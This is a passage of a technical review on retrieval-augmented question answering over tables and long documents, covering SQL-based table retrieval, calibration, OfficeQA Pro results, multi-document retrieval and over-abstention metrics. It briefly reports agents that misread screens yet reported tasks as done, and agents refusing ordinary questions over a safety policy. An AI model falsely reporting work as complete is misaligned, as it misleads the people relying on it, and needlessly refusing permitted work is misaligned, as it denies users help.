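Calculating a percentage of a total requires every row of the table. Yu, Jian and Chen (2025), in *TableRAG*, describe a RAG system that computed a percentage from the few chunks the retriever returned, as if they were the whole table. In such a case, the answer is wrong even if the arithmetic is correct.

Yu and colleagues' remedy is to keep each table whole in a database. A language model writes a query in SQL, the standard database language, and the database does the calculation over all the rows. They tested this on 304 questions about Wikipedia tables with at least 20 rows and 7 columns, and on an older set of table questions that ordinary RAG already handled well.

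| Language model | New questions, ordinary RAG | New questions, with SQL | Older questions, ordinary RAG | Older questions, with SQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 34.5% | 44.2% | 82.6% | 84.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 35.9% | 44.9% | 75.4% | 80.4% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 25.7% | 38.8% | 66.3% | 78.0% |

The gains on the new questions are large, but the test favours the method. A model generated the questions by combining table operations, each with SQL and Python code that produces the answer, so a system that writes SQL is tested only on questions that SQL can answer. Real questions about a manual fit SQL less neatly. The tables also came from Wikipedia in clean form, whereas a database built from a badly parsed scan would contain wrong numbers, and even correct calculations on them would give wrong answers.

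### HTML or Markdown

Even a correctly parsed table has to be given to the model as a string of characters. Markdown separates cells with vertical bars and uses few tokens, but it has no notation for a heading that spans several columns. HTML can represent such headings but uses more tokens. For its Markdown version, *OfficeQA Pro* combined each column's nested headings into one, such as "Sept 30, 1990 > Currency > Total".

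They ran their own agent with eleven models on both versions. Seven models did better with HTML, three did better with Markdown, and one scored the same with both. The researchers concluded that HTML is slightly better, but the average score was 43.1 per cent for HTML and 43.5 for Markdown. Claude Opus 4.5 scored nine points higher with Markdown, which offsets several of the small gains other models made with HTML. With 133 questions, most of these differences could be due to chance. Anyone building a system would do better to test both formats on the model they intend to use than to rely on a general rule.

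### Why a misread table still produces a confident answer

If a 508 in a table is misread as 608 before it reaches the generator, the generator can't detect the error. Its calculation can be sound apart from the wrong number, so a reader has to check the number against the page to catch the mistake.

Models are also overconfident when the table is intact. Voss (2026), in *Calibrated Confidence Estimation for Tabular Question Answering*, gave five models clean tables from Wikipedia and asked for an answer and a confidence between 0 and 100 per cent. A well-calibrated model is right nine times in ten when it reports 90 per cent confidence, but these models were right less often than their reported confidence implied.

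| Model | Average stated confidence | Accuracy | Chance that a right answer got higher confidence than a wrong one |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 99.5% | 76.2% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 98.5% | 69.3% | 54% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5% | 69.0% | 52% |
| GPT-4o mini | 95.5% | 65.6% | 66% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 88.9% | 65.5% | 81% |

If GPT-4o's stated confidence had been accurate, it would have made about 10 mistakes in 2,000 questions, but it made 476. The last column matters more to a user, because an overconfident model can still be useful if it is less confident when it is wrong. Three of the five models score barely above the 50 per cent expected by chance. Asking a model in a separate turn whether its answer was correct did not reliably help either. On a harder set of table questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash was more likely to approve its wrong answers than its right ones.

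Voss found that a better sign of a correct answer was whether it stayed the same when the table's format changed. He gave the models each table as Markdown, HTML, JSON and CSV, and counted how many of the four answers agreed. Accuracy was above 85 per cent when all four agreed and below 40 per cent when fewer than three did. For GPT-4o, this measure ranked a right answer above a wrong one 78 per cent of the time, compared with 52 per cent for the model's own stated confidence. Sampling five answers to the same version of the table worked about as well and cost slightly more.

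This check can miss parsing errors in scanned documents. All four versions come from one parsed table, so if the parser has misread 508 as 608, all four will contain 608 and the answers will agree. Comparing the output of two different parsers, or giving the model the page image as well as the text, would be more likely to expose the error.

The models in this experiment are now old, and newer ones misread far less often. Artificial Analysis' *Browser-based office work for AI agents is solved* (2026) describes 52 tasks in the web versions of Excel, Word and PowerPoint, which agents had to do from screenshots. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Terra and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 98 per cent. They lost the remaining points mostly by misreading the screen, and usually reported the work as done anyway. These tasks are easier than the Treasury questions in one respect, because they don't involve searching long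 scanned documents. The results suggest that misreadings are becoming rarer faster than agents are getting better at flagging them, and a rare error that nobody flags may well be harder to catch.

### Four runs of the same test

Tests of calculation from financial documents go back at least to FinanceBench (2023), whose questions about company filings require a system to extract figures accurately and compute with them. *OfficeQA Pro* adds a search through the whole run of Treasury Bulletins. Its four-way comparison is the clearest experiment so far on where such answers go wrong. Databricks wrote the test and sells the parser that came out best, ai_parse_document, so the results call for some caution.

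The comparison relies on an oracle-page test, which gives the system the pages that contain the evidence, so errors cannot come from failing to find those pages. Each agent answered the 133 questions four times, once for each combination of pages (the whole collection or only the oracle pages) and format (the original PDF files or text from Databricks' parser). All agents could run code and search the web. The scores are for exact answers.

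| Agent | Whole collection, PDF | Whole collection, parsed | Oracle pages, PDF | Oracle pages, parsed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.1% | 54.1% | 60.9% | 66.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 36.1% | 56.4% | 54.9% | 65.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 18.1% | 29.3% | 39.1% | 46.6% |

The Claude agent's row is the easiest to interpret. With the raw collection, the agent had to find the pages, read the scans and do the calculation, and it got 64 questions right. With parsed text, most of the reading was already done, and the score rose to 72. Oracle pages in PDF form removed the search but not the reading, and the score was 81. With both oracle pages and parsed text, the agent got 89 right and still missed 44, even though it no longer had to search and had little left to read from scans. Removing the search gained this agent about twice as many correct answers as supplying parsed text.

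GPT-5.4 shows a different pattern. Parsed text alone added 20.3 points and oracle pages alone added 18.8, but the two together added only 29.3. The gains overlap because parsed text also helps with search. A search program cannot match words in a scan until the scan is converted to text, so when the agent has the whole collection, the gain from parsed text reflects both search and reading. The gain on the oracle pages isolates reading more cleanly. It was 6.0 points for Claude, 10.5 for GPT-5.4 and 7.5 for Gemini.

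This also affects the paper's headline figure, an average relative gain of 16.1 per cent from parsing. That number matches the runs on oracle pages. Over the whole collection, the average relative gain works out at about 44 per cent.

A 6.0-point gain for one agent is smaller than the test's margin of error, so it would be weak evidence by itself. The evidence is much more convincing because all three agents gain in both settings.

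Across the whole collection, parsed text also cut the agents' average time per question from 23.6 minutes with PDFs to 3.9 minutes. The cost per question fell for GPT-5.4 and Gemini but rose for Claude, from $4.55 to $5.93.

### The same pages without an agent

The researchers also gave each model the oracle pages in a single call, with web search but without the agent's other tools. On parsed pages, GPT-5.4 scored 65.4 per cent, the same as it did as an agent. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 57.1, almost ten points lower than as an agent, while Gemini scored 56.4, almost ten points higher. So the extra tools don't reliably improve the calculation, at least with the agent software that each company offered at the time.

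The contrast is sharper with PDF pages, where Claude scored only 36.1 per cent in a single call, against 60.9 per cent for its agent. In a single call the model looks at the page as an image. None of the agents did this, and they relied instead on conversion programs, which the researchers had installed after agents in early runs spent hours installing such programs themselves. The agents' PDF scores therefore depend partly on that free software, and an agent that looked at the pages might do better.

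On PDF pages, GPT-5.4 did about 15 per cent worse on questions about documents from the 1930s to the 1970s than on questions about later ones. The gap for the other two models was about 5 per cent.

### Three parsers and one seller

To compare parsers, Databricks ran its own agent with the same three models on three parsed versions of the whole collection. The parsers included Docling, a free program, and Unstructured.io, a commercial service.

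| Parser | Average score | Cost of parsing the collection | Average cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Databricks' ai_parse_document | 50.4% | $178 | $5.29 |
| Docling | 38.4% | Free software | $8.18 |
| Unstructured.io | 31.1% | $2,670 | Above $8.18 |

A better parse also made questions cheaper to answer, and the next-cheapest option cost 50% more per question. The researchers reduced every parser's output to plain text in reading order, which makes the comparison simple but may fail to use layout information that rival parsers supply. Databricks also chose the rivals and their settings, and it knew the documents well.

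Databricks used its own parser in the runs that separated hard questions from easy ones. Questions on tables that this parser garbled were therefore more likely to stay in the hard set, and questions on tables that only a rival would have garbled were more likely to drop out. This puts the Databricks parser at a disadvantage, so its 12-point lead over Docling may understate its advantage on this collection. The result doesn't show that the parser would lead on engineering drawings or torque tables. Härtfelder raises the same doubt about the original test as a whole in *Confronting Reality*, a report for the German technology site heise, where heAI says it is unclear how well a single collection, however large, represents the variety of documents inside companies.

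### What went wrong in the remaining answers

Databricks' researchers attribute a 40 to 50 per cent failure rate among agents using the original PDFs to parsing errors, such as misread numbers, corrupted text and misaligned tables. They probably mean that parsing errors caused 40 to 50 per cent of the failures. If parsing errors had caused wrong answers to 40 to 50 per cent of all questions, they would account for nearly every mistake the Claude agent made, and giving it parsed text would have raised its score by more than the six points it did.

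When agents were given parsed oracle pages, most of their remaining errors came in the final steps of the calculation. They rounded too early or applied the wrong formula to a statistical question. They also sometimes took a value from the wrong row or column, or found a wrong historical figure on the web. They failed questions about charts because the parsed text left the charts out.

Formula errors can be hard to spot because each formula is valid in some cases. For example, the researchers saw sample variance used in place of population variance. Sample variance divides the sum of squared deviations by one less than the number of values, and suits a sample drawn from a larger group. Population variance divides by the full number and suits a complete set. Revision C has three lubricated torques, 60, 160 and 290 N·m. If they are the complete set, their standard deviation (the square root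 of the variance) is 94.2 N·m. A system that treats them as a sample gets 115.3 N·m, which is 22 per cent higher, even if it reads the values and does the arithmetic correctly.

Some agents rounded intermediate results despite an instruction in the question not to. Occasionally an agent did the arithmetic itself instead of running code and made avoidable mistakes. Developers can fairly easily stop agents from doing their own arithmetic by requiring code for every calculation, but code won't correct a wrong formula.

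### How people did on the same questions

Three annotators answered 30 questions drawn at random from the full set of 246, which includes the easier ones. They had helped write the test but did not answer any question they had written or reviewed. They first searched the whole collection in an online archive with basic search, and later received the oracle pages. The agents' figures are averages over Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview.

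| Who answered | Whole collection | Minutes per question | Oracle pages | Minutes per question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People, PDF | 34.6% | 31.4 | 51.1% | 19.2 |
| Agents, PDF | 50.0% | 15.4 | 71.1% | 5.3 |
| Agents, parsed text | 56.7% | 3.5 | 72.2% | 2.1 |

The agents were faster and more often right than people in every setting. When people had the pages, their most common error was picking a figure that differed subtly from the correct one. They also answered in the wrong unit, gave percentages instead of decimals, and mistyped numbers, such as entering 0.8525 for 0.88525. The agents never mistyped numbers, but they struggled to read the PDFs, and a few refused questions because the content triggered a safety policy.

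The comparison is less conclusive than it looks in the table. Thirty questions is a small sample, and one person's score of 50 per cent on it has a margin of error of about 18 points. The annotators saw the same questions twice, which gave them an advantage in the second round. They knew the documents but were not Treasury analysts, who would be less likely to confuse two kinds of public debt. The experiment does show that a score of 50 or 60 per cent on this test does not mean an agent is worse than an ordinary careful reader.

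### Scores since March 2026

OpenAI's *Databricks brings GPT‑5.5 to enterprise agent workflows* (May 2026) reported that GPT-5.5 was the first model to pass 50 per cent on the test. This must refer to agents working from the original PDFs, because Claude Opus 4.6 had already passed that mark with parsed text. Databricks researcher Arnav Singhvi says in the same piece that GPT-5.4 could not read all the digits in old scans and that GPT-5.5 is much better at it. This fits the March results, in which GPT-5.4 gained the most from parsed text.

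OpenAI also reports a 46 per cent reduction in errors, which looks like a mistake. Bozhinov, in *SOTA results on Databricks OfficeQA*, gives GPT-5.5's score as 52.63 per cent, up from 36.09 for GPT-5.4. Correct answers rose by 46 per cent, from 48 to 70, while errors fell by 26 per cent, from 85 to 63. OpenAI seems to have divided by GPT-5.4's 48 correct answers instead of its 85 errors, the same kind of mistake as dividing by the lubricated torque in the M20 question.

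Bozhinov reports that a rival document system sold by his own company, Parsewise, scored 58.65 per cent against 57.90 for Claude Fable 5, a lead of one correct answer on 133 questions. Parsewise used Google's small Gemini Flash models for both parsing and reasoning, so the result is some evidence that a cheap model with well-prepared text can match an expensive one. Bozhinov also argues that later bulletins have superseded 15 of the 133 reference answers. Databricks had not confirmed this when he wrote, but if he is right, every system's zero-tolerance score is somewhat off.

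Newer models may well beat these scores, including Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced in November. Databricks' second version of the test keeps the zero tolerance, and Databricks reports that agents still lose marks on it by misreading the documents.

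## Questions that need evidence from several pages or documents

Most of the calculations so far used figures from a single table. Other questions need evidence from several places, and missing one piece usually spoils the answer. For example, a system may need to compare the two pump revisions but find only one of the torque tables.

### How missing pieces add up

Suppose a question needs $n$ pieces of evidence, and the retriever finds each one with probability $r$, independently of the others. It finds all of them with probability

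$$P(\text{all found}) = r^n$$

With $r = 0.9$ and $n = 6$, the probability of retrieving all the evidence is $0.9^6$, or 0.53. A retriever that misses one piece in ten would leave nearly half of these questions without complete evidence. To collect all six pieces for 90% of questions, it would have to find each one with probability 0.98.

Real searches are not independent. Evidence is easier to find for some questions than for others, which makes the formula too pessimistic. If $r$ is 1.0 for half the questions and 0.8 for the other half, the average is still 0.9, but the retriever finds all six pieces 63 per cent of the time. The formula can also be too optimistic, because the pieces must share a short list of results. Five chunks from Revision C may leave no room for the one the system needs from Revision B.

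Banerjee, Aijaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading*, tested retrieval on 2,255 questions about 609 news articles. Each question needs two to four facts. The first ten chunks from a dense retriever contained at least one needed fact for 82 per cent of the questions, but all of them for only 19 per cent. A team that counts a search as successful when it finds one relevant chunk would report 82 per cent.

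On a sample of 50 of these questions, they also measured the share of individual facts that the search found. The last two columns below show what the formula predicts from that share if every question needed two facts or three, respectively.

| Chunks retrieved | Facts found | Questions with every fact found | Formula, two facts | Formula, three facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 49.6% | 28% | 25% | 12% |
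| 25 | 68.1% | 44% | 46% | 32% |
| 50 | 76.3% | 58% | 58% | 44% |
| 100 | 84.4% | 64% | 71% | 60% |
| 200 | 96.3% | 90% | 93% | 89% |

The formula fits reasonably well, given the small sample. Retrieving more chunks helps, but the system had to retrieve 200 to get all the evidence for nine in ten questions.

A system can answer correctly without retrieving all the evidence. With ten chunks, GPT-5 answered 60 per cent of the 50 questions correctly, although the search had found every marked fact for only 28 per cent. It therefore answered at least 16 questions correctly without all the marked evidence. It may have guessed, remembered the news, or not needed every fact that the annotators marked. When the researchers gave it all the relevant articles mixed with 20 others, it answered 86 per cent correctly.

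### The right document but the wrong page

A search can find the right document and still miss the page with the answer. Kobeissi and Langlais (2026), in *Decomposing Retrieval Failures in RAG for Long-Document Financial Question Answering*, tested this with 150 FinanceBench questions, each about one company filing. They checked whether any of the first five chunks retrieved came from the right filing, and what share of the pages marked as evidence those chunks covered.

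| Search method | Right filing found | Gold pages found |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword search | 0.32 | 0.07 |
| Dense search | 0.88 | 0.34 |
| Dense search with rewritten queries and a reranker | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| Dense search inside the right filing only | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| Search with a trained page ranker | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The third method performed best among the ordinary methods. A language model writes four imaginary passages that might answer the question, and the system searches with the average of their embeddings.

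The two rows for plain dense search show that it missed 66 per cent of the gold pages when it searched the whole collection, and 40 per cent when the researchers gave it the right filing. So about three-fifths of the loss would have remained even if the system had always chosen the correct document.

Filings reuse the same templates and have similar sections every year. The company name and year in a question help to identify the right filing, but they help little in finding the right page, because every page concerns that company. In the pump manual, a search for the lubricated M16 torque in Revision C might return the assembly chapter, which mentions lubricating M16 bolts but refers the reader to the table for the torque value.

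Better retrieval also improved the answers. On 50 questions with numerical answers, a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, was right on 12 per cent with the best ordinary search, 26 per cent when the search covered only the right filing, and 34 per cent when it covered only the gold pages. Even with the right pages, the model failed on about two-thirds of the questions, so we can infer little from these scores about how a strong model would do.

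Kobeissi and Langlais then trained a model to rank whole pages. Their system picks the 20 best pages and searches for chunks only within them. It raised the numerical score to 30 per cent and found more gold pages than any ordinary method. But about three-quarters of the questions concerned annual reports. On transcripts of earnings calls, the new system found only 10 per cent of the gold pages, while the best ordinary method found 36 per cent. Only 14 questions concerned transcripts, but the drop is large enough that a pump company should test such a ranker on its own kinds of document before relying on it.

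The 0.60 in the table is the result of plain dense search. The paper treats it as an upper bound for search that isn't told which filing to use, but on annual reports the trained ranker, which wasn't told either, beat dense search by 0.62 to 0.56.

### One side of a comparison never retrieved

A comparison question needs evidence about both things being compared, but it may describe only one of them well. In *LaRA*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025) examined comparison questions that a RAG system got wrong. Some had this problem, and others described the comparison so abstractly that the search had little to match.

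The question "By how much did Revision C raise the torque for a lubricated M16 bolt?" needs evidence from the manuals for both Revision B and Revision C. Because it names only Revision C, chunks from that manual will probably fill the first results. Running one search for each revision would solve this, but the system first has to work out that the question involves Revision B.

Sometimes a system can't know what to look for until it has found something else. Banerjee and colleagues ask, for example, "Which character cannot eat Brandade?" The text says that a character named Stuart has been vegan for years, which answers the question because Brandade is a dish of salted cod. The question and that sentence share no important words. To be sure of collecting the evidence for such questions from a text of a million characters, a dense search had to return more than 200,000 characters, so it saved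 much less reading.

Some models also overlook one of two facts when the text contains both. In the same paper, the researchers placed the sentence about the character and a second sentence explaining the dish in a long text, then asked models to cite the lines they had used. Gemini 3 Flash cited each sentence more than 99 per cent of the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5 cited the sentence about the character 65 per cent of the time and the sentence about the dish 21 per cent of the time. This probably overstates the problem, because a model that already knows what brandade is does not need the second sentence, whereas it could not already know the torque table in an unpublished manual.

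### Facts from two documents mixed up

A system may also retrieve everything it needs and then attach a fact to the wrong document. Suppose the generator receives two rows from different revisions of a manual, "M16, 200, 150" and "M16, 200, 160", without the names of the revisions. Each row gives a bolt size, its dry torque and its lubricated torque. A mechanic asks what percentage lower the lubricated torque is than the dry torque in Revision C, which is the source of the second row. If the system takes 150 from the first row, it calculates (200 − 150) / 200 and answers 25 per cent instead of 20. The answer is wrong even though the arithmetic is correct and both figures appear in a real manual.

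Chunks lose their identity this way because the title, date and revision usually appear at the start of a document, far from the table. Banerjee and colleagues tested a remedy on questions about research papers. The system had to search eleven papers, and each question identified its paper by an author's surname or a few words of the title. In one version, the generator received only the retrieved paragraphs. In the other, it also received each paper's title and abstract, with the gaps between paragraphs marked.

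Four of the five models did better with the titles and abstracts, by 0.04 to 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1, and one did worse by 0.04. With 38 questions, a difference of 0.05 amounts to only two answers, so the experiment is weak evidence by itself. The result is consistent with the larger gain on the Treasury Bulletins, where adding names, dates and headings to the chunks raised the average score by seven points.

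Agents that search with text commands can also miss a table's labels. The instructions reproduced in *Muted Distillation* include an example search that prints three lines above and below each match. In a long table, the heading with the year or unit may well be further away, so the agent has to read upwards to find it.

### An outdated figure taken as final

If a mechanic asks for the torque for a lubricated M16 bolt without naming a revision, both pump manuals match the question. A system that finds Revision B first may answer 150 N·m and cite the page where that number appears. The company printed Revision B before it wrote Revision C, so a reader who checks Revision B can't tell that the value has changed without knowing that a later revision exists.

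A rule to use the newest document would fix this case, but it needs exceptions. A mechanic checking an old repair may ask what Revision B specified. The company might also still apply Revision B to pumps built before a certain date. The system therefore needs to find the latest revision that applies, which may require information that neither torque table contains.

Government accounts make the problem worse because the year in a question can lead a search to the wrong document. The US Treasury publishes revised Medicare figures a year later, but a search for Medicare spending in 1990 tends to return the 1990 statement, which has the old figure.

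An agent can deal with this by looking up the same line in later issues after it finds a value. In the collection that *Muted Distillation* describes, each file name contains the year and month, so an agent can put the issues in order before opening any of them. It can't do this for manuals with file names such as "pump_manual_final_2". Even with good file names, the agent must decide how many later issues to check, because the Treasury may revise a figure more than once.

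### Results on OfficeQA Pro V2

Databricks built OfficeQA Pro V2, the second version of its test, around questions that need many documents. Its questions draw on 6.7 documents on average, with a median of 5.5, and 74 per cent of the 90 questions need four or more. Questions in the first version, OfficeQA Pro, draw on about two Treasury Bulletins on average.

One of the hardest examples asks for a forecast of the combined spending of five government agencies in 1989. The agent must collect at least 40 figures from eight annual statements, covering each agency's spending in eight earlier years. It must use the latest revised figures and then fit a specified forecasting model. If the agent had an independent 99 per cent chance of getting each figure right, it would get all 40 right only 67 per cent of the time.

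Databricks developed the test for a competition, the Grounded Reasoning Cup. The 11 university teams averaged 41.1 per cent, and the winners scored 63.3 per cent, with 57 of the 90 questions correct.

Databricks also compared its own agent software, Genie, with the model makers' (Claude Code for Anthropic's models and Codex for OpenAI's), running both on the same models. The announcement gives two averages for the makers' software, 37.5 and 26.0 per cent, because each covers a different set of models.

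| Models | Makers' own software | Genie | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four: Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 37.5% | 52.8% | 15.3 points |
| Five, including Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol | 26.0% | 50.0% | 24.0 points |

The second set includes weaker performers, such as Claude Sonnet 5, which scored 15.6 per cent in Claude Code. Genie's average is nearly the same for both sets, so its advantage is larger where the makers' software did badly. Databricks gives the larger gain more prominence, but the gain of 15.3 points is more relevant to someone choosing software for a strong model.

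Part of the gain probably comes from parsing. Genie worked from text that Databricks' parser had already extracted from the PDFs, while Claude Fable 5 in Claude Code repeatedly tried to parse many documents itself. The Claude Code runs averaged $37.36 per question, about nine times the cost with Genie, although Genie's figure leaves out the one-time cost of parsing the collection. On the first version of the test, parsed text alone raised the agents' scores over the whole collection by 6 to 20 points. Databricks would need to run Claude Code and Codex on the parsed text to show how much Genie itself adds.

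The formula for missing pieces shows why scores on this test can move so much. If every question needed 6.7 documents and every error came from an independent failure on one of them, a score of 37.5 per cent would mean that the agent handled each document correctly 86 per cent of the time, and the best Genie score, 60 per cent, would mean 93 per cent. The real errors are more varied. Databricks lists misread documents, failures to reconcile figures as accounting conventions changed, and confusion about which agencies or categories a figure covers. Still, a modest improvement on each document can produce a large gain on questions that need about seven documents.

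### Whether cross-document questions are the hardest

Questions that span several documents seem likely to be the hardest, and some results support this. *Assessing RAG System Capabilities on Financial Documents* (Lithgow-Serrano, Kletz and colleagues, 2025) compared four RAG designs on more than 600 questions about 46 documents from the bank UBS. One design used ordinary dense search, one searched a tree of summaries, and two used graphs of linked facts. A model judge graded the answers. The last column gives the four designs' average score, from 0 to 1, at each of the test's nine levels.

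| Level | Documents needed | Questions written from | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | One | Original text | 0.66 |
| L1 | One | Original text | 0.81 |
| L2 | One | Original text | 0.70 |
| L3 | Several | Original text | 0.88 |
| L4 | One | Original text, in a customer's words | 0.61 |
| L5 | One | Summaries | 0.56 |
| L6 | One or more | Summaries | 0.47 |
| L7 | Three or more | Summaries | 0.34 |
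| L8 | Every document in a group | Summaries | 0.32 |

The two lowest scores and the highest score are all for cross-document questions. All four designs did best on L3, and one got every L3 question right. The L3 result is uncertain, because the four scores are all whole twelfths, which suggests that the level has only about a dozen questions, and reviewers found half of the L3 questions they checked ambiguous.

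Scores also depend on how the researchers wrote the questions. The four lowest averages belong to the four levels whose questions were written from summaries, including L5, which needs only one document. Within this group, scores fall as the number of documents rises, as the formula for missing pieces would predict. The drop from 0.81 at L1 to 0.32 at L8 therefore can't be due to the extra documents alone, because the L8 questions were also written from summaries.

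In *XL-DocBench*, cross-document questions are barely harder than the rest. GPT-5.4, reading the text of the pages, scored 43.0 per cent on the 165 cross-document questions and 36.6 per cent on the other 1,354. Other systems scored lower on the cross-document questions than on the rest.

| System | One document | Several documents |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, page text | 36.6% | 43.0% |
| SimpleDoc with GPT-5.4 | 44.1% | 43.0% |
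| Claude Opus 4.6, page text | 40.1% | 37.6% |
| GPT-5.2, page images | 23.9% | 14.5% |
| DeepRead with DeepSeek-V3.2 | 27.0% | 12.7% |

Of the 27 combinations of model and method, 13 did better on the cross-document questions and 14 did worse. The average across all 27 was 0.9 points lower on these questions. GPT-5.4's lead of 6.4 points could be due to chance, because the margin of error on that difference is about eight points.

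The results from the bank's documents and from *XL-DocBench* are compatible because the two tests define "cross-document" differently. *XL-DocBench* labels a question by the documents it is about, but the pages that experts marked as evidence may come from only a few of them. Its questions need an average of 2.3 evidence pages. In the test on the bank's documents, an L7 question needs at least three quotations from three documents, and an L8 question needs one from every document in its group.

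The systems also differed in how they got the documents. GPT-5.4 received the text of the related documents directly, up to about 800,000 tokens, so it could not fail by searching in the wrong place, while the four RAG designs had to pick the right documents out of 46. The two systems in the table with the largest drops may have had trouble getting the right pages to the model, but this doesn't explain every result. Kimi-K2.5 has the same 256,000-token window as GPT-5.2, yet when it read page images, it scored 13 points higher on cross-document questions than on the other questions.

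Difficulty therefore seems to depend more on the number of separate pieces of evidence, and on whether the system has to search for them, than on the number of documents. The distance between the pieces also matters. In *XL-DocBench*, the evidence for the median question spans seven pages, so a system that finds one of the pages and reads its neighbours will often collect the rest. For the most spread-out 5 per cent of questions, the evidence spans more than 255 pages, and the longest span is 1,002. The paper also reports that every model reading the documents directly did worse on longer ones, including the models with million-token windows, so fitting the evidence into the window is only part of the problem.

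### Searching or reading the whole document

Giving a model the whole manual ensures that no relevant passage is left out, but it also adds far more irrelevant text. In *LaRA*, Li and colleagues compared this approach with RAG using 2,326 questions about novels, research papers and financial statements. They tested eleven models from 2024 on texts of about 32,000 and 128,000 tokens. The RAG system supplied five chunks of 600 tokens. The table shows how many points higher (+) or lower (−) the models scored on average when they read the whole text than when they used RAG.

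| Task | 32,000 tokens | 128,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Finding one fact | +0.1 | −5.3 |
| Reasoning from the text | +4.7 | −1.4 |
| Comparing two parts of the text | +15.2 | +14.3 |
| Recognising that the text has no answer | −10.4 | −22.4 |
| All tasks | +2.4 | −3.7 |

Reading everything helped most on comparison questions, which fits the finding that the search often missed one of the two passages needed. A limit of five chunks makes such misses more likely. As the system retrieved more chunks, the larger of two Qwen models kept improving, while the smaller one improved and then got worse.

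The overall averages are less informative because one weak model, Mistral Nemo 12B, scored 38 points lower with the whole text at 128,000 tokens. Without that model, the average disadvantage of reading everything shrinks from 3.7 points to 0.2. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro all scored 7 to 10 points higher with the whole text, so the effect of reading everything already depended heavily on the model in 2024.

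The results of *Agri-Query* (Gun and Oksanen, 2025) favour search over giving a model the whole document. The study tested nine models on the 165-page manual for a fertiliser spreader, about 59,000 tokens long. Half of the 108 questions had no answer in the manual. A typical answerable question was about the torque for the vane lock nuts, which is 50 N·m. The system used both keyword and dense search to select three chunks of 200 tokens for the model. With this method, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 88.0 per cent of the questions correctly and the small Qwen2.5-7B answered 86.1 per cent. Both did better than with the full manual.

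This is a fair result for simple look-ups with small models, but we can learn little from it about questions that need evidence from several places, because nearly every answer in the test is in a single place. The comparison also has a flaw, which Gun and Oksanen acknowledge. One model judged the search system's answers and another judged the answers from the full manual, and nobody checked either judge against human graders.

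*The Token Tax of Epistemic Accuracy* found the opposite in 2026 with its manuals for a milling machine, a lathe and a robot arm. It tested two small models, GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.4 nano, on 162 questions, some of which need information from several sections. The models answered 73.1 per cent correctly with all three manuals in the prompt, 65.4 per cent with dense search and 60.8 per cent with keyword search.

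Dense search sometimes led to a right answer when the full manuals didn't. Across the two models, only the full manuals worked in 52 cases, and only dense search worked in 27. The full manuals also cost 26 times as much, about 11.8 cents per question compared with 0.45 cents. Some of that cost is avoidable, because the prompt always contained all three manuals and a question about the lathe hardly needs the other two. The researchers suggest using search by default and the full text when a question seems to need several passages or the search seems unreliable.

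Other comparisons from 2026 also favour reading the whole text when it fits. In *SagaScale*, a test on full-length novels, the best models with million-token windows did better with the entire book than any model did with an agent that searched repeatedly. For nearly all models, the agent did better than a single search. In Banerjee and colleagues' test on eleven research papers, all five models scored higher when they read all the papers than when they used the better of two RAG versions. The margins were 0.05 to 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 1, or only two to five answers.

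This choice is not available for very large collections. At the average of about 770 tokens per page in *XL-DocBench*, the 120,000 pages behind OfficeQA Pro V2 would come to some 92 million tokens, far more than any window in these tests can hold. The documents needed for one question would fit in a million-token window, since the collection's PDFs average 86 pages and 6.7 of them would contain roughly 440,000 tokens. A system could therefore search for whole documents, which was much easier than searching for pages in the FinanceBench experiment, and read them in full. It would still have to find all of them. If it found each document with probability 0.93, as the best ordinary search did in that experiment, it would have the complete set for about 61 per cent of questions that need 6.7 documents.

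## Needless refusals and unsupported answers

When the search misses a document, the generator has to answer from the pages it has or decline, and either choice can be an error. A test that counts only right answers gives zero to both a wrong torque value and a truthful reply that the torque table is missing, although the wrong value could damage a pump.

### Five outcomes

An answerable question has three possible outcomes and an unanswerable one has two.

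| Question | Reply | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Revision C torque for a lubricated M16 bolt | 160 N·m | Right answer |
| The same | 200 N·m | Wrong answer |
| The same | The manual gives no value | Needless refusal (over-abstention) |
| Torque for a lubricated M24 bolt | The manual gives no value | Right refusal |
| The same | 500 N·m | Unsupported answer |

Two error rates follow from the table:

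$$\text{over-abstention rate} = \frac{\text{answerable questions declined}}{\text{all answerable questions}}$$

$$\text{unsupported-answer rate} = \frac{\text{unanswerable questions answered}}{\text{all unanswerable questions}}$$

Suppose a test has 80 answerable and 20 unanswerable questions. A system that declines 12 of the answerable questions and answers 5 of the unanswerable ones has an over-abstention rate of 15 per cent and an unsupported-answer rate of 25 per cent. Neither rate means much alone, because a system can score zero on the first by answering every question and zero on the second by declining every question.

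The second rate misses some unsupported answers, because a system can also answer an answerable question correctly from memory. Finding these requires comparing each answer with the retrieved text, and researchers often use a model judge for this.

Declining is the right response when the search has missed the page, so tests that measure over-abstention strictly fix the text in advance.

Test makers also have to decide which replies count as refusals. *EnterpriseRAG* (2026), a different test from EnterpriseRAG-Bench, tells its model judge to accept any statement that the answer is missing from the text or that the question goes beyond it. The judge must reject guesses and a plain "yes" or "no".

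A harder case is when the manual doesn't mention M24 bolts and the model replies, "This pump has no M24 bolts". The omission doesn't prove that no such bolt exists, since a later revision may add one. *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026) calls this kind of reply a premise denial and counts it as an error on unanswerable questions, even when the model doesn't guess a number.

### Why plain accuracy rewards guessing

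Suppose a test gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a refusal and −c for a wrong answer. A system whose best answer has probability $p$ of being right can expect this score if it answers:

$$p \cdot 1 + (1-p)(-c) = p - c(1-p)$$

Declining scores 0, so answering is better only when the expression is above zero, which means

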